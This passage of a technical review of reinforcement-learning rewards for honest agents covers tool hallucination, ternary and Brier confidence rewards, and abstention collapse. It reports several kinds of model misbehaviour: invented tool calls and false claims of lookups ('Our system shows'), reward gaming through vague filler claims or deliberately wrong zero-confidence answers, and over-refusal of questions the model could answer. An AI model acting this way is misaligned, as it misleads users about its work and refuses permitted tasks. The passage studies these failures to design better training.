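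The researchers then trained this model by replicating ReCall, a method that uses GRPO to teach a model to combine reasoning with tool calls. Each synthetic training task supplied the tools it needed, and the reward depended only on the outcome. At intervals during training, the researchers ran both tests on saved copies of the model. Tool hallucination rose along with the task reward. The trained model hallucinated in 90.2% of the no-tool cases and in every distractor case.

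The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics without any tools, and its tool hallucination still increased. A learned habit of calling tools therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Tool hallucination also increased when they taught reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, and when they just switched a model from direct answers to step-by-step thinking.

The two remedies tried on the ReCall model were an instruction not to use any tool that the prompt did not provide, and DPO with preference pairs for two situations. When the tool was missing, the chosen response said so and the rejected one invented the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it and the rejected one declined for no reason.

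| Version of the model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ReCall training | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With the instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction made little difference. DPO reduced hallucination substantially but also cut the task reward by about a quarter, and the model still hallucinated in more than half of the cases. Yin and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability, which is a large conclusion to draw from two remedies on one model. Song and colleagues built the correction into the reinforcement learning itself and recovered most refusals with a smaller loss of accuracy, though on mathematics problems without tools.

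### Whether reasoning is the cause

Yin and colleagues say that stronger reasoning causes more tool hallucination. All the saved copies came from one starting model, so it is reasonable to conclude that the training caused the increase. It is harder to attribute the increase to reasoning, because both training runs emphasized reasoning but also had the flaw that Song and colleagues identified. The synthetic tasks always supplied the right tools and the mathematics problems needed none, so the model could never earn a reward by admitting that a tool was missing.

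A better test would repeat the ReCall training with some tasks whose tool is missing, and reward the model for saying so. If reasoning improved and hallucination stayed low, the original reward would be a more likely cause of the hallucination than reasoning. Yin and colleagues list new reward designs among the remedies they did not explore. Their strongest evidence that reasoning itself increases hallucination is that switching on step-by-step thinking raised it without any further training.

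The measurements have weaknesses too. The judging model had to count any attempt to create a tool for the task as a hallucination, although offering to create one may sometimes be helpful. The distractor test prompted reasoning models to think first and then call functions, as ReCall trains a model to do. Some of the 100% rate may reflect that habit, much as the rates in Gurram's study depended on the harness.

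Yin and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside the model by measuring how similar its internal activations were before and after training, where 1 means identical. After the mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 on tool queries in the early and middle layers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* presents this drop on tool queries as the mechanism. But after the tool training, similarity fell by about the same amount on both kinds of input, to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the early layers. Tool hallucination rose in both cases, so a drop specific to tool queries cannot explain it in general. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a complete causal account.

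### Larger and newer models

Yin and colleagues also compared standard and reasoning versions of four larger or more recent models.

| Model | No tool, standard | No tool, reasoning | Distractor, standard | Distractor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-671B (V3 and R1) | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
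| Kimi-K2-1T | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The reasoning version did worse in all eight comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. But the rates are far below those of the ReCall model, and in the three largest models the gaps in the no-tool test are small. For Qwen3-235B, the gap of 2.4 percentage points is about seven queries out of 296. The two versions may also differ in ways other than reasoning.

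All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and evidence from other models is mixed. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describes the question as unsettled for models that have had full post-training. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. In *ToolRLA* (2026), hallucinated tool calls fell from about 8% before GRPO training to under 1% after it. However, the system also listed the valid tools at every step, returned an error for unknown tool names, and included examples of recovery in its fine-tuning data, so the drop can't be credited to GRPO alone.

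Confident guessing has persisted in some 2026 models. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April, reached 57% accuracy on a knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the highest score at the time. When a question went beyond what the model knew, it gave a confident wrong answer nearly nine times in ten. The test measured knowledge, not tool use. For newer agents, it seems safer to expect the problem wherever training never rewards admitting that a tool is missing than to expect it from reasoning in general. The 90% rate from a 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to how large the problem is in these agents.

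### A guess earns as much as a lookup

Outcome rewards also let an agent skip tools it does have. Suppose 80% of the shop's parcels are in transit when customers ask about them. For one parcel in transit, the order agent makes four attempts, looking up the order in two and guessing "in transit" in the other two. All four answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and training does not discourage guessing. If a guess begins with "Our system shows", it claims a lookup that never happened and still earns full reward.

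Training favours lookups only on the other 20% of orders. For a parcel back at the warehouse, the two lookups earn 1 and the two guesses earn 0, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. This would be enough to teach the agent to look orders up if lookups always worked, but early in training the agent may misspell arguments or misread results. If only 70% of its lookups lead to a correct answer, always looking earns 0.70 on average, while always guessing "in transit" earns 0.80. Training could then remove the lookups before the agent learns to make them properly. Penalising each call would make this more likely.

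*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images drifted away from using tools during training. Its reward was 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format, with nothing for using a tool. One version was meant to use tools to work with images, but it came to answer directly while keeping the format of an agent. It still scored 75.4% on one visual benchmark. The paper leaves these results out of its main comparison of tool-use methods because the scores no longer measured tool use. Another version, which used tool calls as a text scaffold, collapsed temporarily but was calling tools in 75% of attempts by the end. Both versions had the same reward, so the reward allowed the drift but didn't make it inevitable.

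An outcome reward can increase tool use where guessing rarely works. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The average number of working tool calls per attempt rose from below one to about one, and accuracy improved.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may also influence whether models keep using tools. *PRIOR* (2026) compared models whose fine-tuning examples differed in the number of tool calls and in the amount of reasoning before each call. In attempts that still used tools after reinforcement learning, the average amount of reasoning before the first call was higher than at the start for two of these models, rising from 306 to 391 tokens in one and from 266 to 385 in the other. This fits the idea that well-planned calls are more likely to produce correct answers and so earn a reward,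 but the comparison does not isolate planning as the cause.

An outcome reward reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including bad tool calls. In successful coding runs with at least one hallucinated call, Shan and colleagues counted an average of 3.1 per run.

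## Rewards that score an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer

The order agent loses its incentive to guess when a wrong answer scores far enough below an admission of ignorance. The usual design is a ternary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer.

### The confidence at which answering pays

If an answer has probability q of being correct, giving it earns on average

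q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−k) = (1 + k)q − k

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when q is greater than k / (1 + k).

| Penalty k | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | any |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

Suppose again that 80% of the shop's parcels are in transit when customers ask, and that the lookup for order 5512 fails. With k at 1, guessing "in transit" still earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so training would favour the guess over "I couldn't find it". The admission scores higher only if k is above 4.

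A smaller penalty is enough to make lookups worthwhile. If 70% of lookups lead to a correct answer and the agent abstains after the rest, always looking up the answer earns an average of 0.70. Always guessing earns 0.8 − 0.2k, which is less than 0.70 once the penalty k exceeds 0.5.

A model that judged its chances accurately and followed the rule exactly would be right on at least k / (1 + k) of the questions it answered. He, He and colleagues (2026) derive this bound in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and warn that a trained model may not meet either condition.

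### The same threshold inside a GRPO group

GRPO never sees q, only the rewards in each group. For the earlier group of one correct answer, one admission of ignorance and two wrong answers, the ternary reward changes the advantages as follows:

| Reward | Advantage if correct | If abstaining | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Ternary, k = 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
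| Ternary, k = 3 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |

With the ternary reward, training encourages the abstention, though less than the correct answer.

Because abstaining earns 0, its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative. That happens when the share of correct answers among the attempts that answered is below k / (1 + k), so GRPO applies the threshold to the group's success rate. If three attempts are correct and one abstains, the abstention's advantage is −1.73. Wei and colleagues saw this effect in training, where abstention became more common in groups that otherwise contained only wrong answers and less common in groups with at least one correct answer.

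However, the size of the penalty still has no effect in a group with only two distinct rewards. If one attempt abstains and three are wrong, the advantages are the same whether k is 1 or 100, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the abstention's advantage would be 0.75 with k at 1 and 2.25 with k at 3. The size of k does affect the advantages in groups that contain correct, wrong and abstaining attempts, but He et al. found that such groups were rare in training and became rarer.

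### From knowledge graphs to TruthRL

Ternary rewards for question answering are older than today's chat models. *Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) trained a small network to answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. The network earned 10 for a correct answer, 0 for "no answer" and −0.1 for a wrong one. On a public dataset, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 25% to 40%, while it declined to answer about 42% of the questions. Work on factuality in 2023 and 2024 relied more on fine-tuning and preference pairs. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned models only on facts the models had already learned, or used DPO to train them toward the more factual of two responses.

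Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, combines GRPO with a ternary reward in which k is 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to grade each answer against a reference. Their main measure, truthfulness, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

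The baselines included prompting alone, fine-tuning on the reference answers, and an earlier reinforcement learning method, RLKF. Another baseline, R-Tuning, fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in all of 256 attempts. The researchers also ran their own method with a binary reward. These are the results for Llama with retrieved documents:

| Method | Correct, CRAG | Wrong, CRAG | Truthfulness, CRAG | Truthfulness, average of four sets |
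|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 48.8% | 43.5% | 5.3 | −16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 1.4 | −17.8 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 15.2 | −8.7 |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 18.9 | 1.6 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 20.8 | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | 25.6 |

The fairest comparison is between the binary and ternary versions. On CRAG, the ternary reward led to 3.7 percentage points fewer correct answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones than the binary reward. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. The loss of correct answers could be larger without retrieved documents. Averaged over the four sets, Qwen's correct answers fell from 22.7% with prompting alone to 18.6% after TruthRL, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

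Truthfulness is also the average of the reward that TruthRL trains on, so TruthRL has an advantage on this metric over baselines trained for something else. Its pattern of abstentions is more independent evidence. The trained Llama model abstained on 84.5% of a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. On school-level mathematics, which it had not trained on, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems and solved slightly more than the untrained model. R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

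On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, TruthRL answered 15.0% of questions correctly and 15.9% wrongly, even though a penalty of 1 for wrong answers should make a model answer only when it is more than 50% confident. It would have scored slightly higher by declining every question.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a, the threshold becomes (a + k) / (1 + k). With k at 1, their three settings give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

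| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 |

Abstentions and errors both changed in the direction expected from the arithmetic. The middle setting had the best truthfulness score, which is unsurprising because that score also counts an abstention as 0.

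Training on new attempts from the updated model seems to matter as well as the reward. DPO on a fixed set of pairs, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer to questions the model could not answer, left 43.7% of CRAG answers wrong. Rebuilding the pairs from the updated model reduced errors to 29.5% by the third round, but they rose again in the fourth.

### Choosing a penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with several penalties for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34.4%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 88.6% to 95.8%, but the share of all problems it solved fell from about 89% to about 63%. A penalty of 1 reduced correct answers much less, to 87.6%, with 6.25% wrong.

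A separate experiment used logic puzzles and a smaller model. With errors scored at 0, the model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84. With each error scored at −20, it averaged −2.36, while the model trained with a penalty of k = 10 averaged 0.56. The right penalty therefore depends on how much harm errors do in use. A penalty of k = 20 was too high, and the model trained with it abstained on everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines this collapse as a general hazard.

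Stating the penalty in the prompt was no substitute for training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. On school-level mathematics problems, the models almost never abstained, and their error rates barely changed. Newer models may respond better.

The threshold formula can fail to predict how a trained agent behaves. In one of Godin and colleagues' settings, a correct answer earned 0.625 and a wrong one lost 0.1, which implies a threshold of about 14%. An agent trained with an ordinary binary reward got about 25% of the questions right. At that accuracy, answering every question under these rewards would have earned about 0.08 per question, but the network trained with them answered almost none and earned about 0. A likely reason is that abstaining was the better choice early in training,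 when nearly all its answers were wrong.

A developer might prefer one model that accepts a confidence threshold at the time of use, such as 95% for the refund agent and 60% for the chat agent. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this by putting a random threshold t in each training prompt and penalising errors by t / (1 − t), but the trained model did not adjust to the threshold. The paper attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which hides the size of the penalty in most groups.

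Without the division, prompts with a 99% threshold would dominate the update because their penalty for a wrong answer is 99. He and colleagues therefore gradually scale the rewards down during training. By the end, a correct answer at threshold t receives 1 − t and a wrong one receives −t. The threshold stays the same because the scaling applies equally to every outcome for a given prompt.

When the stated accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target therefore did control the model's behaviour, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy would have got about 81%.

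For search agents, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question. The method estimates how often an earlier version of the model answers the question correctly and sets the base reward for abstaining at one minus that rate. The base reward is therefore low for questions the earlier version usually answers correctly and almost 1 for those it rarely does.

### Paying abstention as much as a correct answer

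Chen and colleagues use a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which gives a response 1 if it contradicts none of the retrieved evidence and 0 otherwise.

The prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots. Before training, the researchers collect up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a keyword search selects the eight passages closest to the model's response. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then reads the prompt, the response and the passages. If it finds that any part of the response contradicts the passages, the whole response earns 0.

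This check looks for contradictions and does not require support. If the order agent wrote "Our system shows that the parcel left today" without doing a lookup, the evidence might not contradict the claim. To use this reward against fabrication, a developer would have to require support in the trajectory for each claim about the agent's work.

For short answers, a correct answer and "I don't know" both earn 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model's answer is correct with probability q, answering earns q on average, while abstaining always earns 1. A model that maximised only this reward would never answer unless it was certain. When Godin and colleagues gave equal rewards for correct answers and "no answer", their network learned to always give "no answer".

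After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, which covers obscure facts, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

| Qwen3-8B | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, out of all questions | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Correct when told to guess | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

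The last row suggests that the model still had the knowledge and had learned when to withhold an answer. It withheld answers fairly selectively, losing only about 2 percentage points of correct answers on PopQA while avoiding 44 points of wrong ones. Even so, three in five of the PopQA answers it did give were wrong.

Chen and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing constant abstention. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of training gives each response a probability proportional to

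probability under the starting model × exp(reward / β)

Correct answers and abstentions have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. Wrong answers lose nearly all their probability because β is only 0.001. Three invented questions illustrate the result.

| Question | Before: correct / abstain / wrong | Ideal result: correct / abstain |
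|---|---|---|
| Mostly known | 60% / 1% / 39% | 98% / 2% |
| Seldom right | 10% / 1% / 89% | 91% / 9% |
| Almost unknown | 0.1% / 1% / 98.9% | 9% / 91% |

The model abstains mainly where it had almost no chance of being right. The group comparison also helps, because when every attempt in a group is either correct or an abstention, all the rewards are equal and training doesn't push the model to replace correct answers with abstentions. Godin and colleagues' network had neither protection, since they trained it without group comparison and didn't keep it close to a competent starting model.

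This protection depends on the starting model. If the model already abstained often on questions it could answer, the equal reward would preserve that behavior, whereas a ternary reward would correct it.

The effect on other skills was small. Across ten benchmarks for instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming, the average score rose from 61.6 to 62.2 for Qwen3-8B and fell from 58.7 to 58.2 for Qwen3-4B. But the researchers stopped training if the score on any of these benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so part of this stability comes from the stopping rule.

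### Rewards on stated confidence

An agent can also give its best answer together with a probability that it is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the following reward:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

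If the true chance of being correct is q, the average Brier penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model cannot change the last term by stating a different confidence. The term (c − q)² is zero only when c equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance. For an answer that is correct 70% of the time, the average rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
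|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.45 |

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is q − q(1 − q), which equals q². This rises with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

That result depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. With it in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and honestly stated confidence scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0. The deliberate error scores higher whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. In a toy prediction task designed to be uncertain, a model that Damani and colleagues trained this way gave an invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every time. The Brier version kept making real predictions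 and got 34% right. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not fall into giving invalid answers and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

The Brier reward is closely related to the ternary one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives confidence rewards by adding up abstention rewards over every threshold t. Suppose a model that states confidence c answers at each threshold below c and abstains at the rest, with each threshold weighted by 2(1 − t). A correct answer then earns a total of 2c − c² and a wrong one −c², the same as under Damani and colleagues' reward. Training with that reward therefore in effect trains the model for all penalties at once, with the most weight on the lower thresholds.

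In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that come with several paragraphs of text, after removing the evidence from some of the paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
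| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Accuracy barely fell, and calibration improved greatly on the training task. On unfamiliar tasks, the average gap was still large, at 21 percentage points. Calibration improved less for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on the training task was 0.23, compared with 0.36 after training for correctness only.

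Damani and colleagues also report better calibration than a model trained with an abstention reward, which had a calibration error of 0.31. But to get confidences from that model, they told it never to abstain, which prevented it from doing what it had learned. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the approaches by expected reward and found the opposite. On mathematics, a model trained similarly to Damani's to state its confidence matched theirs when errors had no penalty but received less reward when they did.

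In a pipeline, a stated confidence helps only if something acts on it. If the order agent writes "returned to warehouse, 55% confident" and the harness passes on only the status, the refund agent will pay £60 based on a status that the order agent was only 55% confident in. A harness that kept the number could block refunds below 95% and still let the chat agent give a tentative reply.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

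A long answer may contain 20 true statements and three false ones, so a single grade of right or wrong discards information. Usually, one model instead splits the response into separate claims, and a verifier checks each claim against retrieved passages. The reward is the share of claims that the passages support. Chen and colleagues tested such a reward based on VeriScore, an existing tool for checking claims.

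A model can raise this score by saying less. Adding a claim raises the expected share of supported claims only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the response. If 90% of the claims in a response have support, dropping one with an 85% chance of being supported raises the expected score. A response containing only a safe sentence such as "Couriers sometimes return parcels" scores 100% but gives the customer no information about order 5512.

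Giving +1 for each supported claim and −k for each unsupported one would remove this incentive. Leaving a claim out would count as abstaining, and including it would raise the expected score when its chance of being true exceeded k / (1 + k). But the model could collect points by adding true statements that nobody asked for.

Chen and colleagues saw models exploit the VeriScore reward by including irrelevant facts and vague, obviously true statements. Training with this reward reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the overall quality of responses, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Rewarding overall quality alone raised the share of false claims to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error increased the quality judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

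Their all-or-nothing reward reduced false claims further, to 37.5%, and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9. The steady score is surprising because this reward should favor brevity even more. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, a response with one claim passes 95% of the time, one with ten claims 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time.

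The trained model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had removed mostly false ones. The KL penalty again seems to have limited the loss of information. When Chen and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, β, a value of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented them. But they used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the main experiment and 0.003 for the 4-billion one, so a weight that avoids such answers probably has to be found separately for each model.

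## How error penalties cause over-refusal, and the proposed repairs

A penalty for wrong answers can also cause over-refusal, where an agent abstains from tasks it could have done. In an extreme case, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything.

### An agent that stops practising

Suppose the order agent is new to the shop's database and only 20% of its answers are correct, because it misspells arguments and misreads records. If a correct answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, then answering earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better for now. Even if practice would raise the agent's accuracy to 90%, where answering earns 0.8 on average, it won't get that practice once it stops answering.

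The opportunities to learn disappear quickly. These are the figures for groups of four attempts, if each answer has a 20% chance of being correct:

| Attempts that give an answer | Groups with a correct answer | Groups with only abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% | 66% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 96% |

A group with only abstentions leaves the model unchanged, so learning stops once nearly all groups look like this.

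In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, and they tried four different rewards for abstaining. Before training, and without the option to abstain, the 2-billion-parameter Granite model answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 67.5%.

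| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Granite's share of correct answers fell from 46.4% to 15.0% when the threshold rose above its average accuracy. Qwen's initial accuracy was above all four thresholds, and it kept answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but Granite's drop is too large to dismiss.

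### How hard questions silence easy ones

A model that followed the threshold rule would decline the hard questions and keep answering the easy ones. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why training can silence both. The collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it in the class of models analysed:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
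- The decision to answer depends on a few parameters that all questions share, including a confidence signal with fixed upper and lower limits.
- Abstaining is a separate action, which the model either takes or does not take.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on half of its questions and 20% accurate on the other half, for an average of 55%. With a penalty of 1, answering everything earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the first condition fails and there is no collapse. With a penalty of 4.5, answering everything earns about −1.48, but the ideal policy would still answer most of the easier half. The researchers simulated this case with a strong signal of which questions were easy. The ideal policy answered 46.9% of the questions, while the policy trained with the penalty answered none.

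For one question, let p be the probability that the model answers and q the probability that its answer is correct. Behind p is a score v, which the logistic function converts to a probability, and v₀ is its value before training. With a penalty of k for errors and a KL penalty of weight β, training pushes v in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [ (1 + k)q − k − β(v − v₀) ]

If each question had its own v, that v would settle where the bracket is zero. For example, a model might start out answering 99% of the time (v₀ ≈ 4.6), with k = 1 and β = 0.04. For a question it gets right 90% of the time (q = 90%), v would rise to 24.6, and the model would practically always answer, as the designer wanted. For a question with q = 20%, v would fall to −10.4, and the model would answer only about three times in 100,000, which is also what the designer wanted.

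When the questions share parameters, their pushes add up. If the hard questions push harder in total, v falls for the easy ones too.

### Why the KL penalty may not prevent it

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, where it answered nearly everything, but its effect weakens along with the reward's once the model rarely answers. The penalty term in the formula, β(v − v₀), grows in size as v falls below v₀. However, the formula multiplies both the penalty and the reward by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

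Total abstention also incurs only a small KL penalty. The KL divergence of a model that never answers from one that answers 99% of the time is log 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.04, the penalty for never answering is 0.18 per question, much less than the 0.6 in average reward that the model gains by abstaining if 20% of its answers would be correct. Reversing the two models in the divergence would make the penalty infinite and keep the model answering occasionally, but standard training uses the other direction.

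Chen and colleagues credited the KL penalty with preventing constant abstention in their experiment. Their ideal result allows training to correct wrong answers, whereas the main proof of collapse holds answer accuracy fixed. A KL penalty may therefore be more useful when the model can still improve its answers than when it can only choose whether to give them.

The main theorem describes how fast the collapse proceeds. Let L(t) be the average loss of points per question after training time t. During the collapse,

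c₁ / (t log² t) ≤ L(t) ≤ c₂ / t

where c₁ and c₂ are constants for the particular run. In plain words, the average reward rises towards zero, at a rate between these two limits. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement while the model gives fewer and fewer answers.

These limits apply to training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With GRPO, the loss shrinks faster at first, roughly as 1/t², until fewer than about one attempt per group gives an answer. After that, each group has at most two distinct rewards, so training behaves as if the penalty were 1, whatever its actual size. With a penalty of 4 for the refund agent, training in this phase would encourage answers that are right between 50% and 80% of the time, which the designer wanted the agent to withhold. Some developers discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones, but this does not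 repair the collapse because the expected push per sampled response stays the same.

### The collapse in real models

The researchers tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They chose a mix of easy and hard questions for which answering every question would lose points overall, and required the model's first token to indicate whether it would answer or refuse. They tracked its responses to 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had learned to refuse questions it could answer correctly.

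A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000. All three pairs of runs gave these results, which is good evidence that the hard questions caused the silence on the easy ones. By the end of the collapsed runs, the reward and the KL penalty had almost no effect on training.

In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model had almost stopped answering by step 10, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then partly recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering was 1.0 but the mean was only 0.65, so it had resumed answering some questions and not others. The theory predicts a late recovery, but few developers would continue training for 6,000 steps while the model answers almost nothing.

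These runs show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but the researchers designed the training mixture to produce it. They tested one model family, using a forced choice on the first token. An agent that refuses in its own words, perhaps after several searches, may behave differently.

### Training a confidence report instead

The proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and the harness withholds answers below a threshold once the model is in use. The reward is

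α × correct + 1 − (c − correct)²

With α at 1, this is Damani and colleagues' reward plus a constant. The average reward changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c), with no additional factor that shrinks it. If the model reports 1% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time, the rate is 1.78, so training still pushes the confidence up strongly.

The weight α determines whether the model also has a reason to improve its answers. The average reward changes with accuracy at a rate of α − 1 + 2c, where c is the model's reported confidence. If α is 0, the rate is negative whenever confidence is below 50%, so a model can earn more reward by getting hard questions wrong more often and reporting low confidence. If α is 1, the rate is zero for a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence, so that model has no reason to improve. Any α above 1 keeps the rate positive, and the experiments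 used 2.

On the same mixture of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage (the share of questions it answers) rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in one run. The researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state. They did not test confidence written as text, which an agent in a pipeline would be more likely to use.

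### Why ternary rewards have sometimes worked

Wei and colleagues trained with a ternary reward, and their model learned to abstain usefully without collapsing. The collapse analysis attributes this partly to their penalty of 1. GRPO made the penalty behave as if it were 1, so it had no effect on theirs. Their training data may also have failed to meet the first condition for collapse, because retrieved documents make questions easier.

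The results for Llama fit this explanation. With retrieved documents, it got slightly more CRAG questions right than wrong before training, so answering gained points on average. Qwen's results without retrieved documents fit less well. It got far more questions wrong than right before training, yet its share of correct answers fell by only about 4 percentage points. These are test results, and the condition concerns the training questions, so they can't confirm or rule out the explanation.

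According to the collapse analysis, reward would also rise slowly during a collapse, so reward curves are poor evidence against one. The first condition may also be common on hard questions. On a 2025 knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, at least 33 of the more than 36 models had negative scores with an error penalty of 1.

### KARL and the abstention trap

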